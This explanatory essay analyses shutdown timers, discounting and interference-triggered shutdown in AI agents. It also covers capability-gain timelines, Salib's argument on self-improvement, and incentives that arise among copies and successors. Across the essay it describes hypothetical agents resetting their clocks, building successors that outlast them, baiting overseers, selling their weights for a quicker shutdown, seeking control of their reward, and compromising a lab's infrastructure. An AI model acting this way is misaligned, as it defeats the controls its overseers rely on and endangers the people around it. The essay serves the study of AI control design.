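Deadlines and discounting both limit how long an agent will prepare, but only discounting reduces its reward for every minute it spends preparing. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, a paper on how programs should use limited computing time, defines two similar cases. With a fixed deadline, an action has the same value at any time before the deadline, so a program should choose the highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. With a fixed time cost, an action's value falls by c for each unit of time, so the program should choose the procedure with the highest q − ct, where q is the procedure's quality and t is its running time.

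Suppose an agent has finished its task with ten minutes left and will receive 100 points for a successful shutdown. It gets one attempt, which is more likely to succeed the longer it prepares. The table gives its expected reward. The last column assumes the deadline is secret and equally likely to fall at any moment in the ten minutes.

| Preparation | Chance of success | Known deadline | Loss of 0.1 points a minute | Loss of 0.5 points a minute | Secret deadline |
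|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99% | 99 | 98.9 | 98.5 | 89.1 |
| 5 minutes | 99.9% | 99.9 | 99.4 | 97.4 | 50.0 |
| 9 minutes | 99.99% | 99.99 | 99.09 | 95.49 | 10.0 |

With a known deadline, the agent prepares for nine minutes to gain less than one percentage point, because it has no other use for the time. A loss of 0.1 points a minute reduces the preparation to five minutes, and a loss of 0.5 points a minute reduces it to one.

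A deadline the agent doesn't know in advance also makes it hurry, but only if the deadline arrives without warning. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* includes a proof that if a signal announces the deadline and the program can respond at once, adding a better procedure at the end never makes the program worse. An agent that expects such a signal can therefore keep improving its plan until the signal comes.

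*Time-Critical Reasoning* (2013) uses the word "urgency" for cases in which value falls steadily with delay, and discounting is one of them. But ordinary discount rates are too low to matter over a few minutes. At 1 per cent a day, a reward of 100 loses only 0.0007 points a minute, so the agent would still prepare for nine minutes. Discounting would have to remove about three quarters of the reward's value every day to cause a loss of 0.1 points a minute.

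### Whether any shutdown is certain

The timer's proof assumes that there is a plan that is certain to work. One commenter objected that an agent may never be completely sure that it has shut down, so it would have a reason to set up some form of control that outlasts it and could complete the shutdown if the first attempt failed. davidad replied that under the proof's assumption, the agent doesn't need this backup.

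The commenter answered with Cromwell's rule, the principle that nobody should assign a probability of exactly 0 or 1 to anything that could conceivably turn out otherwise. By this rule, no plan is certain. davidad had already granted that cosmic rays can disturb a computer, and that an agent that understood its own hardware might conclude that no action is perfectly reliable. A simpler trained agent would probably never see evidence of this.

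If the most reliable plan fails with probability ε, a slightly modified proof shows that an optimal agent shuts down with probability at least 1 − ε − 1/C. But the agent can now gain by reducing ε. For the laundry robot with C = 100 and a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure, the expected penalty is 1 point, the reward for a minute of folding. With C = 10,000, it is 100 points, ten times the maximum reward for the whole task. The robot would then abandon the laundry if doing so reduced its risk of failure by more than a tenth.

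davidad therefore advises against making C so large that 1 − 1/C exceeds 1 − ε. The gain would then probably be too small to justify building a successor, a new agent that would make sure of the shutdown. This rule keeps the expected penalty from exceeding the full value of the task. However, an agent at that limit would still give up almost the whole task for certainty, so designers should keep C well below 1/ε.

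The commenter's other objection is harder to answer. The advice about C assumes that the agent would lose something by creating a successor, but an agent that has finished its task with half a day left has no better use for the time. The commenter wrote that it will "pick up whatever scraps of expected utility might be left".

Suppose the laundry robot finishes after six minutes and estimates a 0.9999 chance that its off switch will work. With a penalty of 1,000 points, the remaining doubt lowers its expected score by 0.1 points, so the robot gains from reducing that doubt in any way that doesn't lower its score elsewhere. The best way may be harmless, such as pressing the switch immediately and using the other four minutes to try again if it is still running. But some failures would be discovered only after it had stopped, such as a forgotten copy that the designers' rule counts as the same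 robot. It would have to deal with these before pressing the switch, and it has four spare minutes to do so.

The commenter wondered whether satisficing, or aiming for a good enough result instead of the best one, would help. davidad thought it probably would, and suggested an agent that minimises something like its energy use once it has reached its maximum expected reward. But if the agent can always gain slightly more reward, it never reaches the maximum and never starts on the second aim. A direct penalty for running time would work better. If the robot loses 0.2 points for every minute it runs, running another minute is not worthwhile even if it would make shutdown completely certain, but folding laundry for up to 1 point a minute still is.

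### Tampering with the clock and doubting it

davidad argues that an agent on a shutdown timer has no motive to set its clock back, because it judges any change to itself by its present reward, and a false clock would lead it to run past the limit and incur the penalty. Similarly, a traveller with a train to catch has no reason to set their watch back. The bank-account proposal put the clock on a distant space probe because an agent that earns reward until a deadline does seem to have this motive.

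This argument holds only if the reward depends on the actual time. If it does, a robot that sets its clock back by five minutes earns nothing for the extra folding and probably loses 1,000 points. If the reward system instead reads the time from that clock, the extra folding earns up to 5 points, and the robot can delay the penalty as long as it can keep resetting the clock. The second case applies to the bank-account agent, because its code accepts any timestamp with a valid signature.

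Designers of a real system have to measure time with some clock, so they would need to make the agent care about the time itself and not the clock's reading. davidad also warns that a trained system may pursue a goal with no time limit when it meets situations unlike those in training.

A clock may be wrong even if nobody has tampered with it. Another commenter argued that a time-bounded agent with any doubt about the time will keep working in case its clock is wrong. This is true if the agent has a deadline but no penalty for working past it. If it thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that its clock is two minutes fast, working for two minutes after the apparent deadline adds up to 0.02 points to its expected reward without risking a penalty.

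The shutdown penalty reverses this effect. Suppose the laundry robot thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that its clock is two minutes slow. Folding through the last two minutes would earn it at most 2 points but carry an expected penalty of 10 points, so it stops after eight minutes. But it would spend up to two minutes checking the time if it could then safely use the rest of the ten minutes. Doubt about the time therefore gives it a reason to acquire better instruments, and designers can remove most of that reason by giving it an accurate time signal that is easy to check.

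Doubt about the time is more dangerous if the robot is still running when its clock shows that the limit has passed. If the clock is right, the robot has already incurred the penalty and can no longer affect its reward. Its choices matter to its reward only if the clock is fast and there is still time to shut down. It would therefore do whatever made shutdown before the limit most likely in that case, even if that seriously harmed people.

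A commenter extended this to an agent that sees some chance of one day building a time machine. After its deadline, the agent might devote itself to going back and increasing its past reward. davidad replied that the penalty for staying on is C times the task reward the agent could gain, and that reinforcement-learning algorithms, which train systems by reward, treat past reward as fixed. The second point is stronger because an agent that could change its past reward could presumably cancel the penalty too.

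### An AI that stops when it suspects interference

A timer stops the AI at a set time, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Stuart Armstrong's *New(ish) AI control ideas* (2015) links to a series of short posts on controlling AI, including designs for an AI that works inside a simulated world.

*Simpler, cruder, virtual world AIs* describes a version with only a deadline. The AI is rewarded only for what happens before time T. Its operators switch it off at T and read its output only afterwards, so it should have nothing to gain by manipulating them. But if there is even a small chance that the AI values what happens after T, it may add something manipulative to its output, provided that doing so doesn't reduce its reward. Because a deadline alone doesn't penalize the AI for using more time, it can make such additions without losing reward whenever it has time to spare.

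Armstrong also proved a theorem about a discounted shutdown reward that depends on whether outsiders are interfering. The AI knows the rules of its simulated world and considers two hypotheses: W, that the world follows these rules exactly, and W′, that random changes also occur, which is how outside interference would look to the AI. The designers want the AI to work while it believes W and to shut down once W′ becomes likely enough.

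*Virtual models of virtual AIs in virtual worlds* suggests using such an AI to find drugs likely to bind to a particular site on a protein. If the AI found itself developing abilities that its model of the world could not explain, it would consider W′ more likely, which would bring it closer to shutting down.

In the theorem, the AI earns between a and 1 for each turn it runs, where a is slightly less than 1, and it discounts by γ per turn. Shutting down earns a reward R′ if W′ is true and nothing if W is true. For simplicity, the calculation below counts the ordinary reward only if W is true, which does not affect the result. Let f(x) = (1 − x)/x, the odds against W′ when its probability is x. For any two probabilities q < p with

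f(p)/f(q) < 1 − γ,

designers can choose a and R′ so that the AI always shuts down when the probability of W′ is above p, and never shuts down while it is below q.

To see why, suppose the probability of W′ is p. Shutting down now is worth pR′. If the AI waits, the best it can hope for is to learn on the next turn which hypothesis is true. It then shuts down if W′ is true, or earns 1 per turn for ever if W is true. Waiting is therefore worth at most pγR′ + (1 − p)/(1 − γ), and shutting down now is better if

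R′ > f(p)/(1 − γ)².

Now suppose the probability is q. Running for ever at the lowest reward is worth (1 − q)a/(1 − γ), which is more than the value of shutting down, qR′, if

R′ < a · f(q)/(1 − γ).

The condition in the theorem ensures that some value of R′ satisfies both inequalities when a is close enough to 1.

If γ = 0.9, a = 0.9, p = 0.5 and q = 0.05, then R′ must be between 100 and 171. With R′ = 150, the AI shuts down when it thinks interference is 50 per cent likely, because shutting down is worth 75 and waiting is worth at most 72.5. It carries on when it thinks interference is 5 per cent likely, because shutting down is then worth 7.5 and carrying on is worth at least 8.55. The theorem doesn't determine what it does between these two probabilities.

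A more patient AI has a wider uncertain range, because it loses less by waiting for more evidence. With p at 50 per cent, q must be below about 9 per cent when γ is 0.9, and below about 1 per cent when γ is 0.99. Designers can narrow the range by guaranteeing the AI's behaviour only when its belief has stayed above p, or below q, for n turns. γⁿ then replaces γ in the condition, so with γ = 0.9 and n = 10, q can be as high as 39 per cent.

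The theorem also covers an AI that could become more capable by waiting. The calculation already assumes that waiting brings perfect knowledge and the highest possible reward on every later turn, so greater capability could not make waiting more attractive. But it also assumes that the shutdown action always works. If the AI in the example had a single attempt, with an 80 per cent chance of success now but certain to succeed if it waited one turn, it would wait, because the delay reduces the reward by only 10 per cent.

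Designers also have to decide which kinds of interference W′ covers. As *The alternate hypothesis for AIs in virtual worlds* explains, one part of the hardware may make more errors than the rest. An AI that allows each bit a separate error rate will notice this sooner than one that assumes a single rate.

The errors might also depend on what the AI does, for example if heavy calculations strain the hardware. Armstrong would not let the AI consider this possibility, even if it is true, because the AI might then form theories about the outside world and test them, perhaps by setting out bait and watching whether people react. W′ can therefore include only disturbances that the AI does not cause. Armstrong expects that designers could test their choice of W′ before running a dangerously powerful AI, but a weaker AI might pass such a test only because it had not thought of using bait.

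## What becoming more capable would cost: time and the risk of changed goals

The examples so far have used arbitrary values for the delay d, such as ten minutes, five days and a month. In practice, an agent could achieve some capability gains in an afternoon, while others would take a whole company years. The agent also has to consider that the resulting system may no longer have the goal that led the agent to seek the gain.

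### Quick gains and slow ones

An agent can improve quickly by using more of what already exists. It can rent computing power, run extra copies of itself, or connect to better tools. Improvement is slower when it requires something new, such as research into better training methods or another training run, in which computers adjust the billions of numbers inside a model (its weights).

*When AI builds itself*, from the AI company Anthropic, gives a rough price for running copies of an AI. It describes a project in which Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week closing roughly 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97 per cent of the gap in 800 hours of combined working time, using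 about $18,000 of computing. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

A single agent working round the clock would take 33 days to do 800 hours of work. Ten copies would take a little over three days if the work divides evenly. The work costs $22.50 an hour. A gain of this kind therefore takes days, and the agent needs money or somebody else's computers rather than a scientific breakthrough.

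Improving its own mind is much harder for an agent acting alone. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that today's AIs understand their weights no better than people understand their own neurons, so they can't simply edit themselves. An agent would have to retrain itself. For a leading model, that means obtaining a copy of the weights and running a very large computing cluster, probably for weeks or months, without the cluster's owner noticing.

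Training small, specialised helpers is more realistic. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up code that trains a small AI. In April 2026 its model Claude Mythos Preview sped the code up about 52-fold, whereas a skilled person needs four to eight hours to speed it up fourfold.

An agent without its developer's resources also lacks help from the developer's staff. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that when the company's coding agents succeeded at researchers' tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, a human had intervened at least once in over half of the cases. An agent working in secret would have nobody to correct it, so its projects would fail more often and take longer.

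The agent then has to use its new ability, which can take longer than acquiring it. In the space-probe proposal, the probe has been flying for ten years when the agent starts work. A craft twice as fast would need another ten years to catch it, and one ten times as fast would need more than 13 months, plus the time to build and launch it. Breaking the probe's signature scheme has no such minimum time, so an agent in a hurry would research that instead.

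### How fast a whole laboratory might improve

The newcomer asked about becoming vastly more capable, and most estimates of how long that would take concern an intelligence explosion. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, describes the general idea that progress may speed up once AI systems can design and build better AI systems. The classic version requires only better software and no new chips.

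The most detailed forecast is the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which estimates the time from an "automated coder", an AI that can replace a leading company's entire coding staff, to superintelligence. It defines a superintelligence as an AI that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, is ahead of the best humans by twice as much as they are ahead of the median professional. The model gave a 26 per cent chance that the transition would take less than a year and a 43 per cent chance of less than three years. One author raised these figures to 30 and 60 per cent, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip-making and of the wider economy.

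The time needed depends largely on whether each improvement makes the next one easier. The model tracks how many times faster AI makes research, and compares the time each doubling of that speed-up takes with the time the previous one took. If the first doubling takes a month and each later one takes 0.7 times as long as the last, ten doublings take 3.2 months. If each takes 1.2 times as long, ten doublings take 26 months. The model's median ratio is 1.2, counting only improvements in "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. In 38 per cent of its simulations, the doublings get faster. More computing power and better coding would shorten these times.

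A mid-2026 update by the AI Futures Project (2026) added the time needed to train a new AI with each improved method, which the earlier model had ignored. This made very fast intelligence explosions less likely. To allow for unknown bottlenecks, one author also gave a 25 per cent chance that the step from automated coder to an AI matching top experts at virtually everything must take at least six months. These forecasts assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

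*A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) is a research note from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. Its model has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. It uses deliberately conservative assumptions and takes current growth in computing power and algorithms as given. Even so, research output rises 300-fold to 3,000-fold by 2035 in most simulations.

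Davidson and Houlden work instead from past trends in how efficiently AI reaches a given level of performance, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* In reply to a reader, one of them agreed that how far software could improve is much more uncertain than their simulations allowed, which makes very large explosions more likely.

Laboratories have already automated much of the work. Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase in May 2026. In a March poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would without AI, although Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. The company also said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry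 out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. High-level planning was still a tiny part of what its agents produced.

There is less agreement on where this leads. In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) expects AI research to become automated from end to end. Scientific American quotes a more sceptical academic, Giansiracusa, who expects AI to keep improving but isn't sure that progress will speed up. One author at the AI Futures Project estimates that AI makes coders at the leading companies twice as fast, that the speed-up factor minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20 times. On these estimates, an automated coder would arrive in roughly 21 months, the time it takes for the factor minus 1 to grow from 1 to 19.

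All of these estimates concern whole laboratories, with their staff, data and computing clusters. A lone agent would have to find the same ideas with far fewer resources. The shortage of computing power matters most, because researchers have to test their ideas. The AI Futures Project expects further progress in coding to help a laboratory less and less as it runs short of computing power for experiments. An agent could use its developer's computers without permission, but the developer can cut off its access. When OpenAI discovered on 20 July 2026 that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down the service it used for training. The laboratory estimates are therefore closer to a minimum than to a best guess for a lone agent.

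### The discount rates at which the project stops paying

The table applies the earlier stopping rule to three delays: three days for running copies, and one year or three years for an intelligence explosion with a laboratory's resources. Each figure is the highest discount rate at which the project is still worthwhile. The two middle columns are for an agent with a single attempt at shutdown and a constant shutdown reward. The last two are for an agent that could either shut down now for a reward of 100 or try to win control of the clock, which would earn it 1 a day forever if it succeeded and nothing if it failed.

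| Delay | Chance of shutdown rises from 0.90 to 0.999 | Chance of shutdown rises from 0.01 to 0.999 | Control of the clock is certain | Control of the clock has a one-in-ten chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 3.5% a day | 153% a day | 0.97% a day | 0.10% a day |
| 1 year | 0.029% a day | 1.3% a day | 0.32% a day | 0.076% a day |
| 3 years | 0.0095% a day | 0.42% a day | 0.16% a day | 0.055% a day |

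An agent that already has a 90 per cent chance of shutdown would have to be very patient to wait for an intelligence explosion. It would wait one year only if it discounted the future by less than about 10 per cent a year, and three years only if it discounted by less than 3.5 per cent a year.

Such an agent would usually do better with a quick, modest gain. If three days of work with extra copies raised its chance of success from 0.90 to only 0.95, the work would be worthwhile at any discount rate below 1.8 per cent a day. That is about 60 times the limit for a year-long project that brings near-certainty. If the shutdown reward also falls to zero within a month, only quick gains can help the agent collect it.

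Delay gives much less protection against an agent that seeks control of the clock. Lengthening the delay from three days to three years divides the limits in the second column by 365. But the limit for certain control of the clock falls only to about a sixth of its earlier value, and the limit for a one-in-ten chance of control falls by less than half. An agent patient enough to risk its shutdown reward for a small chance of endless reward is also patient enough to wait a few years for it. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, it would spend three years to get that one-in-ten chance.

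### Salib's argument that an AI would not want to improve itself

The discussion so far has assumed that the agent keeps the same goal as it becomes more capable. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2024), a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that the agent often could not count on this. He starts from the standard reasons for people to fear advanced AI. A very capable system can have almost any goal, it will probably seek resources and protect itself, and it is hard to give it the goal its makers want. These reasons don't depend on the maker being human, so they apply equally to an AI that is considering building a better AI or turning itself into one.

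Copying its goal into an improved system may not serve an AI's interests, even if the goal is simple and easy to copy. Salib considers a paperclip-making AI that receives reward for the paperclips it makes itself. If it builds a more capable AI with a copy of that reward rule, the new AI receives reward only for its own paperclips and becomes a stronger competitor for the same metal.

Both systems could share one reward rule, so that each benefits from the other's paperclips. Salib thinks this also fails because of goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI learns to pursue something that only accompanied reward during training. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which needed a key, where keys were scarce. When they moved it to a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest.

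A paperclip AI might similarly have come to value bending metal. A more capable system trained with the same reward might discover that casting paperclips is more efficient, and come to value casting instead. The new system would make more paperclips, but the original AI would regard this outcome as a disaster. The original could not easily pass on its goal of bending metal, because that goal is spread across weights that nobody knows how to read.

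According to Salib, whether an AI holds back for this reason depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk in doing so, and aligning an improved system, which means giving it the AI's own goals. In two of the six possible orders, the AI recognises the risk first and waits until it has the other two abilities. In three, it can align an improved system before it recognises the risk, so it improves itself as far as it can without pausing. In the remaining order, it starts improving itself, notices the risk partway through, and stops until it has solved alignment.

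Salib expects AIs to become able to recognize the risk first, then to improve themselves, and then to solve alignment, because each ability seems to require most of the skills needed for the previous one, plus others. Most people can follow the argument that AI is dangerous, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off once AIs are about as capable as people, "at least if AIs have their way".

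The last condition matters a great deal because an AI can explain a risk without acting on it. Salib's evidence that AIs recognize the risk early included GPT-4, which could explain the risk and even apply it to AIs that build AIs. Much more capable systems now do a large share of the work of building their successors, because their developers tell them to. This doesn't refute an argument about AIs that pursue their own goals over long periods. Salib also acknowledged that people might push AI past the human level whatever the AIs preferred.

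The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues the opposite, that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, for the same reason that Omohundro and Bostrom gave. But its argument is about an AI that can read and edit its own weights, or has worked out how to build an AI that is easier to understand. By Salib's account, such an AI would have gone a long way towards solving alignment, and would have much less to fear from improving itself. The disagreement is mostly about whether AIs will be able to improve themselves before they can solve alignment.

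### Improvements that leave the goal alone

Readers of a shorter version on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, objected that many improvements carry little of this risk. One said they would happily accept faster processors and more memory if they were an AI running on silicon, and would add a calculator or a search engine before changing the core of their own mind. Another listed ways an AI could improve, including better knowledge of the world, more copies of itself, and narrow AIs that act as "fingers". Salib agreed that such changes are less likely to alter an AI's goals, but doubted that they would transform what it can do.

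He also had doubts about hardware. An AI that wanted much faster chips might have to build a factory, which people would probably notice. Much greater speed could also change the AI's behaviour, since a mind running thousands of times faster than its surroundings would face different trade-offs. These replies are persuasive for a thousandfold speed-up but weak for a doubling.

Another reader proposed copies that delete themselves after a short time or at the end of a task and never make further copies, so their goals would have little chance to drift. This seems right for a few days of work. But Salib's broader worry, that each copy has self-interested goals, still applies from the start.

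Another suggestion was that an AI could make small changes, test each one, and keep backups. Salib replied that an AI whose goals had changed would not want to restore a backup. An AI could let an unmodified copy make that decision, but the copy would then have to control a system more capable than itself, which is the problem the AI was trying to avoid.

The risk of changed goals discourages an agent from pursuing slow capability gains, which involve new training, but does little to discourage quick ones. An agent facing imminent shutdown would prefer the quick gains anyway, because they take less time.

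### Whether the argument applies to an agent that wants to be shut down

Salib argues that an AI may lose resources it needs to a more capable one, or be destroyed by it. A shutdown-seeking agent has little use for resources once it can reach its switch, and it wants to be destroyed, provided its reward counts destruction as shutdown. Salib also suggests that AIs may hold back human research because people stop running old models when they have better ones. A shutdown-seeking agent has the opposite incentive, because helping its developers build a replacement may be an easy way to get itself retired.

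It does have reason to fear a change that leaves it wanting to stay on. Let m be the chance that the project changes the agent's goal in this way, so that it never shuts down. The agent then waits only if

(1 − m) · e^(−rd) · p₁ > p₀.

An agent that does not discount and could raise its chance of shutdown from 0.90 to 0.999 would accept retraining only if m, the risk that retraining changes its goals, were below about 10 per cent. If it could go from 0.9999 to certainty, m would have to be below 0.01 per cent, which no present method of retraining could guarantee. But an agent that has only a 1 per cent chance now, and could reach 0.999, would accept any m below 99 per cent. Even if it discounted at 1 per cent a day and the project took a year, it would accept an m of up to 61 per cent. The risk Salib describes would therefore deter an agent that can already reach its switch, which had little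 reason to improve anyway, but would do little to deter one that can't.

Shutdown may also be an easier goal to preserve than most, because it is easier to define. Salib's reply still applies to a trained agent, which may not have learned exactly that goal, and retraining could change its values again. A programmed agent that follows an explicit formula doesn't have this problem.

A separate helper with a copy of the AI's goal would want itself shut down, so it would stop helping as soon as it could reach its own switch, though it wouldn't compete with the original as a second paperclip maker would. The original would do better to build a helper whose goal is to shut the original down. The original wouldn't need to care what else the helper wanted or what it did afterwards, so it would lack the caution that Salib expects of an AI with lasting goals.

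A cautious agent would also face a delay. Salib expects a sensible AI to solve alignment before making itself more capable, but people have worked on alignment for years without solving it. An agent that discounts at 1 per cent a day would not wait that long, even if its chance of being shut down now were only 1 per cent, so it would have to accept the risk of changed goals or give up on becoming more capable.

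Salib's argument is stronger against an agent that wants control of the clock, because that agent needs its future self to keep valuing the same reward for as long as it earns it. In the earlier example, where control was worth ten times as much as shutting down now, the agent needed a 6.25 per cent chance of success. If the project also had an even chance of changing the agent's goal, and a changed agent would earn nothing the present one values, the required chance would rise to about 17 per cent. It would stay at 6.25 per cent for an agent that could gain control of the clock with extra copies and rented computers, without changing its weights.

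## How other agents, copies and successors change the incentive

In the cases so far, an agent gained from greater capability only if it was still running, and still cared about the benefits, when they arrived. If there are other agents, it may be able to sell those benefits in advance or leave them to a copy that starts after it has stopped.

### Selling a benefit that comes too late

A laundry robot that a timer will shut down in ten minutes gains nothing directly from resources that arrive next year. But one commenter on the timer proposal pointed out that another agent might want them. The robot could build a second AI that runs for years and gathers resources, and promise some of them to an agent that helps with the folding now.

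The trade is possible because the two agents value the same thing differently. A project that will produce $1,000 in 100 days is worth 3 cents today to an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 per day, and $905 to one with a factor of 0.999. A sale at any price in between leaves both better off. If the impatient agent can sell the result in advance, the buyer's discount rate replaces its own in the stopping rule. Similarly, an owner of Fisher's growing trees who expects to die next year need not cut down a young forest, because a younger buyer will pay for the standing trees.

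Another commenter noted that the buyer can be short-sighted too. If the working periods of several time-bounded agents overlap, each can sell to the next, and together they may pursue long-term power that none of them cares about. But such a chain is fragile, because if each sale has a 90 per cent chance of going through, ten in a row have a 35 per cent chance.

The buyer also has to trust the second AI to deliver what the robot owes, because the robot will have been switched off by then. The buyer would want to check this, but nobody can yet read an AI's goals from its weights. If the robot knows the code to the front door, it can avoid this problem by selling the code instead, which it can hand over immediately without building anything or becoming more capable.

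The timer's author accepted the objection, because a timer doesn't affect incentives that come from other agents. Limiting reward helps more. If the robot can earn at most 1 point a minute and already averages more than 0.8, it has no reason to spend two of its ten minutes arranging a trade.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes a similar danger in AIs that mainly want to do well in training and evaluations, for example by getting a high reward for the current task. Developers can satisfy many such AIs with few resources, but so can anyone else who might control the reward later, including a person or another AI trying to take power. A promise of later reward could sway an AI that cares about the reward assigned to its present action, whenever somebody assigns it, but not an AI that heavily discounts distant dates. Redwood Research thinks such promises would be credible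 if the AIs involved looked capable of taking over, because keeping them would take so few resources.

The proposed remedy is for developers to give the AI most of what it wants before a rival can, as long as it appears to cooperate. If the AI already receives 99 per cent of its maximum possible reward, a rival can add very little. This works only if the reward has an upper limit, because otherwise a rival can always offer more. Redwood Research considers the remedy speculative and warns that it might make the AI less useful.

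An outsider could bribe a shutdown-seeking agent by offering a quicker shutdown. Suppose an AI with a discount factor of 0.99 per day must work for a year before its operators shut it down, and an outsider offers to shut it down in ten days in return for a copy of its weights. The AI gains from accepting if the outsider has more than a 2.8 per cent chance of keeping the promise, even if accepting means the operators will never shut it down.

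### A new copy every morning

The bank-account agent works for one day, but its owner will still want money tomorrow. A commenter on the 2021 question therefore expected the owner to start a new copy each day. Each copy would earn more if yesterday's had set up a profitable trade, so a series of one-day agents might still gather power. The owner could use a different agent each day, but would lose the profits from this coordination and might fall behind less careful competitors.

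Another participant objected that the first day's agent has no reason to help the second. The first agent's score depends only on what happens by the end of its own day, and the second agent cannot return the help after the first has finished.

The commenter replied by comparing two agents. Agent A maximises its expected return over one day, while A′ maximises its expected return over ten days, assuming that a new copy of A′ will start each morning. The commenter claimed that A′ would earn more per day than A over, say, 100 days, so training that rewards one-day returns should produce A′.

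Suppose each copy earns 10 from ordinary trading and can spend 1 on preparations that will earn tomorrow's copy an extra 3.

| | Yesterday's copy prepared | Yesterday's copy did not |
|---|---|---|
| Today's copy prepares | 12 | 9 |
| Today's copy does not | 13 | 10 |

Today's copy earns 1 more by not preparing, whatever yesterday's copy did. Yet copies of A, which never prepare, earn 10 a day, while copies of A′, which always prepare, earn an average of 11.97 a day over 100 days, with 9 on the first day and 12 on each later day.

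The objector answered that today's copy can see what yesterday's copy left, take the benefit and prepare nothing. Yesterday's copy has shut down and cannot take the benefit back. An agent that maximised its one-day return would therefore earn 13 and behave like A. The commenter replied that A′ need not be reasoning about repayment or cooperation, because preparing is just how it acts.

Whether a copy that does reason about the choice would prepare depends on its decision theory, the rule it uses to judge its options. Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its action would cause. Today's choice cannot change yesterday, so a causal agent does not prepare. An evidential agent chooses the action with the best expected outcome, treating the choice itself as evidence. If today's copy has not yet looked at the account, its decision to prepare is evidence that yesterday's copy,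 running the same code, also prepared. Preparing is then better if it raises by more than a third the probability that yesterday's copy prepared. Once today's copy has looked, its decision gives it no new evidence about yesterday, so it stops preparing.

Under functional decision theory, an agent chooses as if it were setting the result of a calculation that all its copies perform. Such an agent still prepares after seeing what yesterday's copy left, because if its rule were to take the benefit and leave nothing, yesterday's copy would have left nothing either. The objection that today's copy can check therefore defeats the evidential argument but not the functional one.

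*Open Problems with Myopia* applies this kind of reasoning to a button that gives a reward of 1 now and a loss of 10 in the next episode. An agent that thinks its predecessors decide as it does would not press the button. The post suggests building agents with a "dumb decision theory", which would always act selfishly towards their own copies and never become or create agents of another kind. Causal agents meet most of these requirements, but the post predicts that they would rewrite themselves because cooperative agents do better. A one-day trader has less reason to do so, since rewriting itself today cannot make yesterday's copy more generous.

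The 2021 debaters also tried to work out which strategy training would settle on. They scored each strategy by taking its earnings for a day in a market where it had always traded and subtracting the most that any strategy could earn there that day. In the example, A scores 10 − 10 = 0 and A′ scores 12 − 13 = −1, which favours the objector. But a strategy could also set traps for copies that abandon it. If each copy arranges for tomorrow's copy to lose 2 unless it continues the preparations, a copy that stops earns 13 − 2 = 11 instead of 12, so even a causal agent would continue. One debater doubted that anyone could set such a trap by trading shares, but the other had in mind an AI that could do more than trade.

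### What selection does to one-step agents

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested a very similar choice. Their agent played against its own previous move. Cooperating lowered its immediate reward by half a point and raised its reward at the next step by a full point. The discount factor was zero, so the agent was supposed to ignore the next step and never cooperate.

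With ordinary training, the learner almost never cooperated with its future self. When Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, large populations often learned to do so, even though each learner's discount factor was still zero. In this method, many learners train side by side, and copies of the best-performing fifth regularly replace the worst-performing fifth. Ordinary training compares one action with another, whereas copying the best performers favours learners that are benefiting from their earlier cooperation. An owner who keeps whichever trading system earned most over the past year is selecting in much the same way.

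Cooperation also appeared without any selection among learners. In three of five runs with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from past rewards, the agent kept cooperating about 80 to 90 per cent of the time. It usually repeated its previous action, so when it cooperated, it usually also received the point earned by cooperating the time before. Q-learning wrongly credited some of that point to the current action.

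Krueger and colleagues then moved the learners between copies of the environment, so that the next learner to arrive got the benefit of the previous one's cooperation. This resembles using a different trading agent each day. Moving the learners reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary training, although groups of ten learners with selection after every step still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. The remedy did not work well in a more complicated simulation of news recommendations.

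The commenter's argument for A′ is therefore plausible for some training methods and wrong for others. The argument matters for capability gain because a chain of copies can complete research that no single copy has time for. If a project costs 1 a day until it is finished and then adds 3 a day, an agent that counts ten days would start it only if it could finish within seven. Ten days was only an example, and selection based on earnings over several years could favour copies that take on much longer projects, even if every copy's official score covers one day.

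### Successors without a time limit

An agent that builds a successor has no automatic reason to give it a short horizon, because adding a time limit takes effort and a short-sighted agent doesn't care about harm after its own horizon. Conitzer worries that a shutdown-seeking AI might create several powerful AIs before it stops, for example to make sure its shutdown succeeds.

Goldstein and Robinson consider an AI that must produce enough paperclips before people will shut it down. One worry is that it might build specialised helpers that do not want to be shut down. Goldstein and Robinson expect it to build helpers that want shutdown too. They argue that a helper might learn the wrong goal or pursue its goal in an undesirable way, so the AI has the same reason to be careful as people have when they build AIs, and wanting shutdown is a safety measure that suits any task.

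This reply resembles Salib's argument about the fear of changed goals, but an AI that expects to be shut down soon needs its helper to behave only until then. If the helper has a 0.1 per cent chance of escaping each day, the risk that it escapes is 2 per cent for an AI that will be off in 20 days, but 97 per cent for people who keep the helper for ten years.

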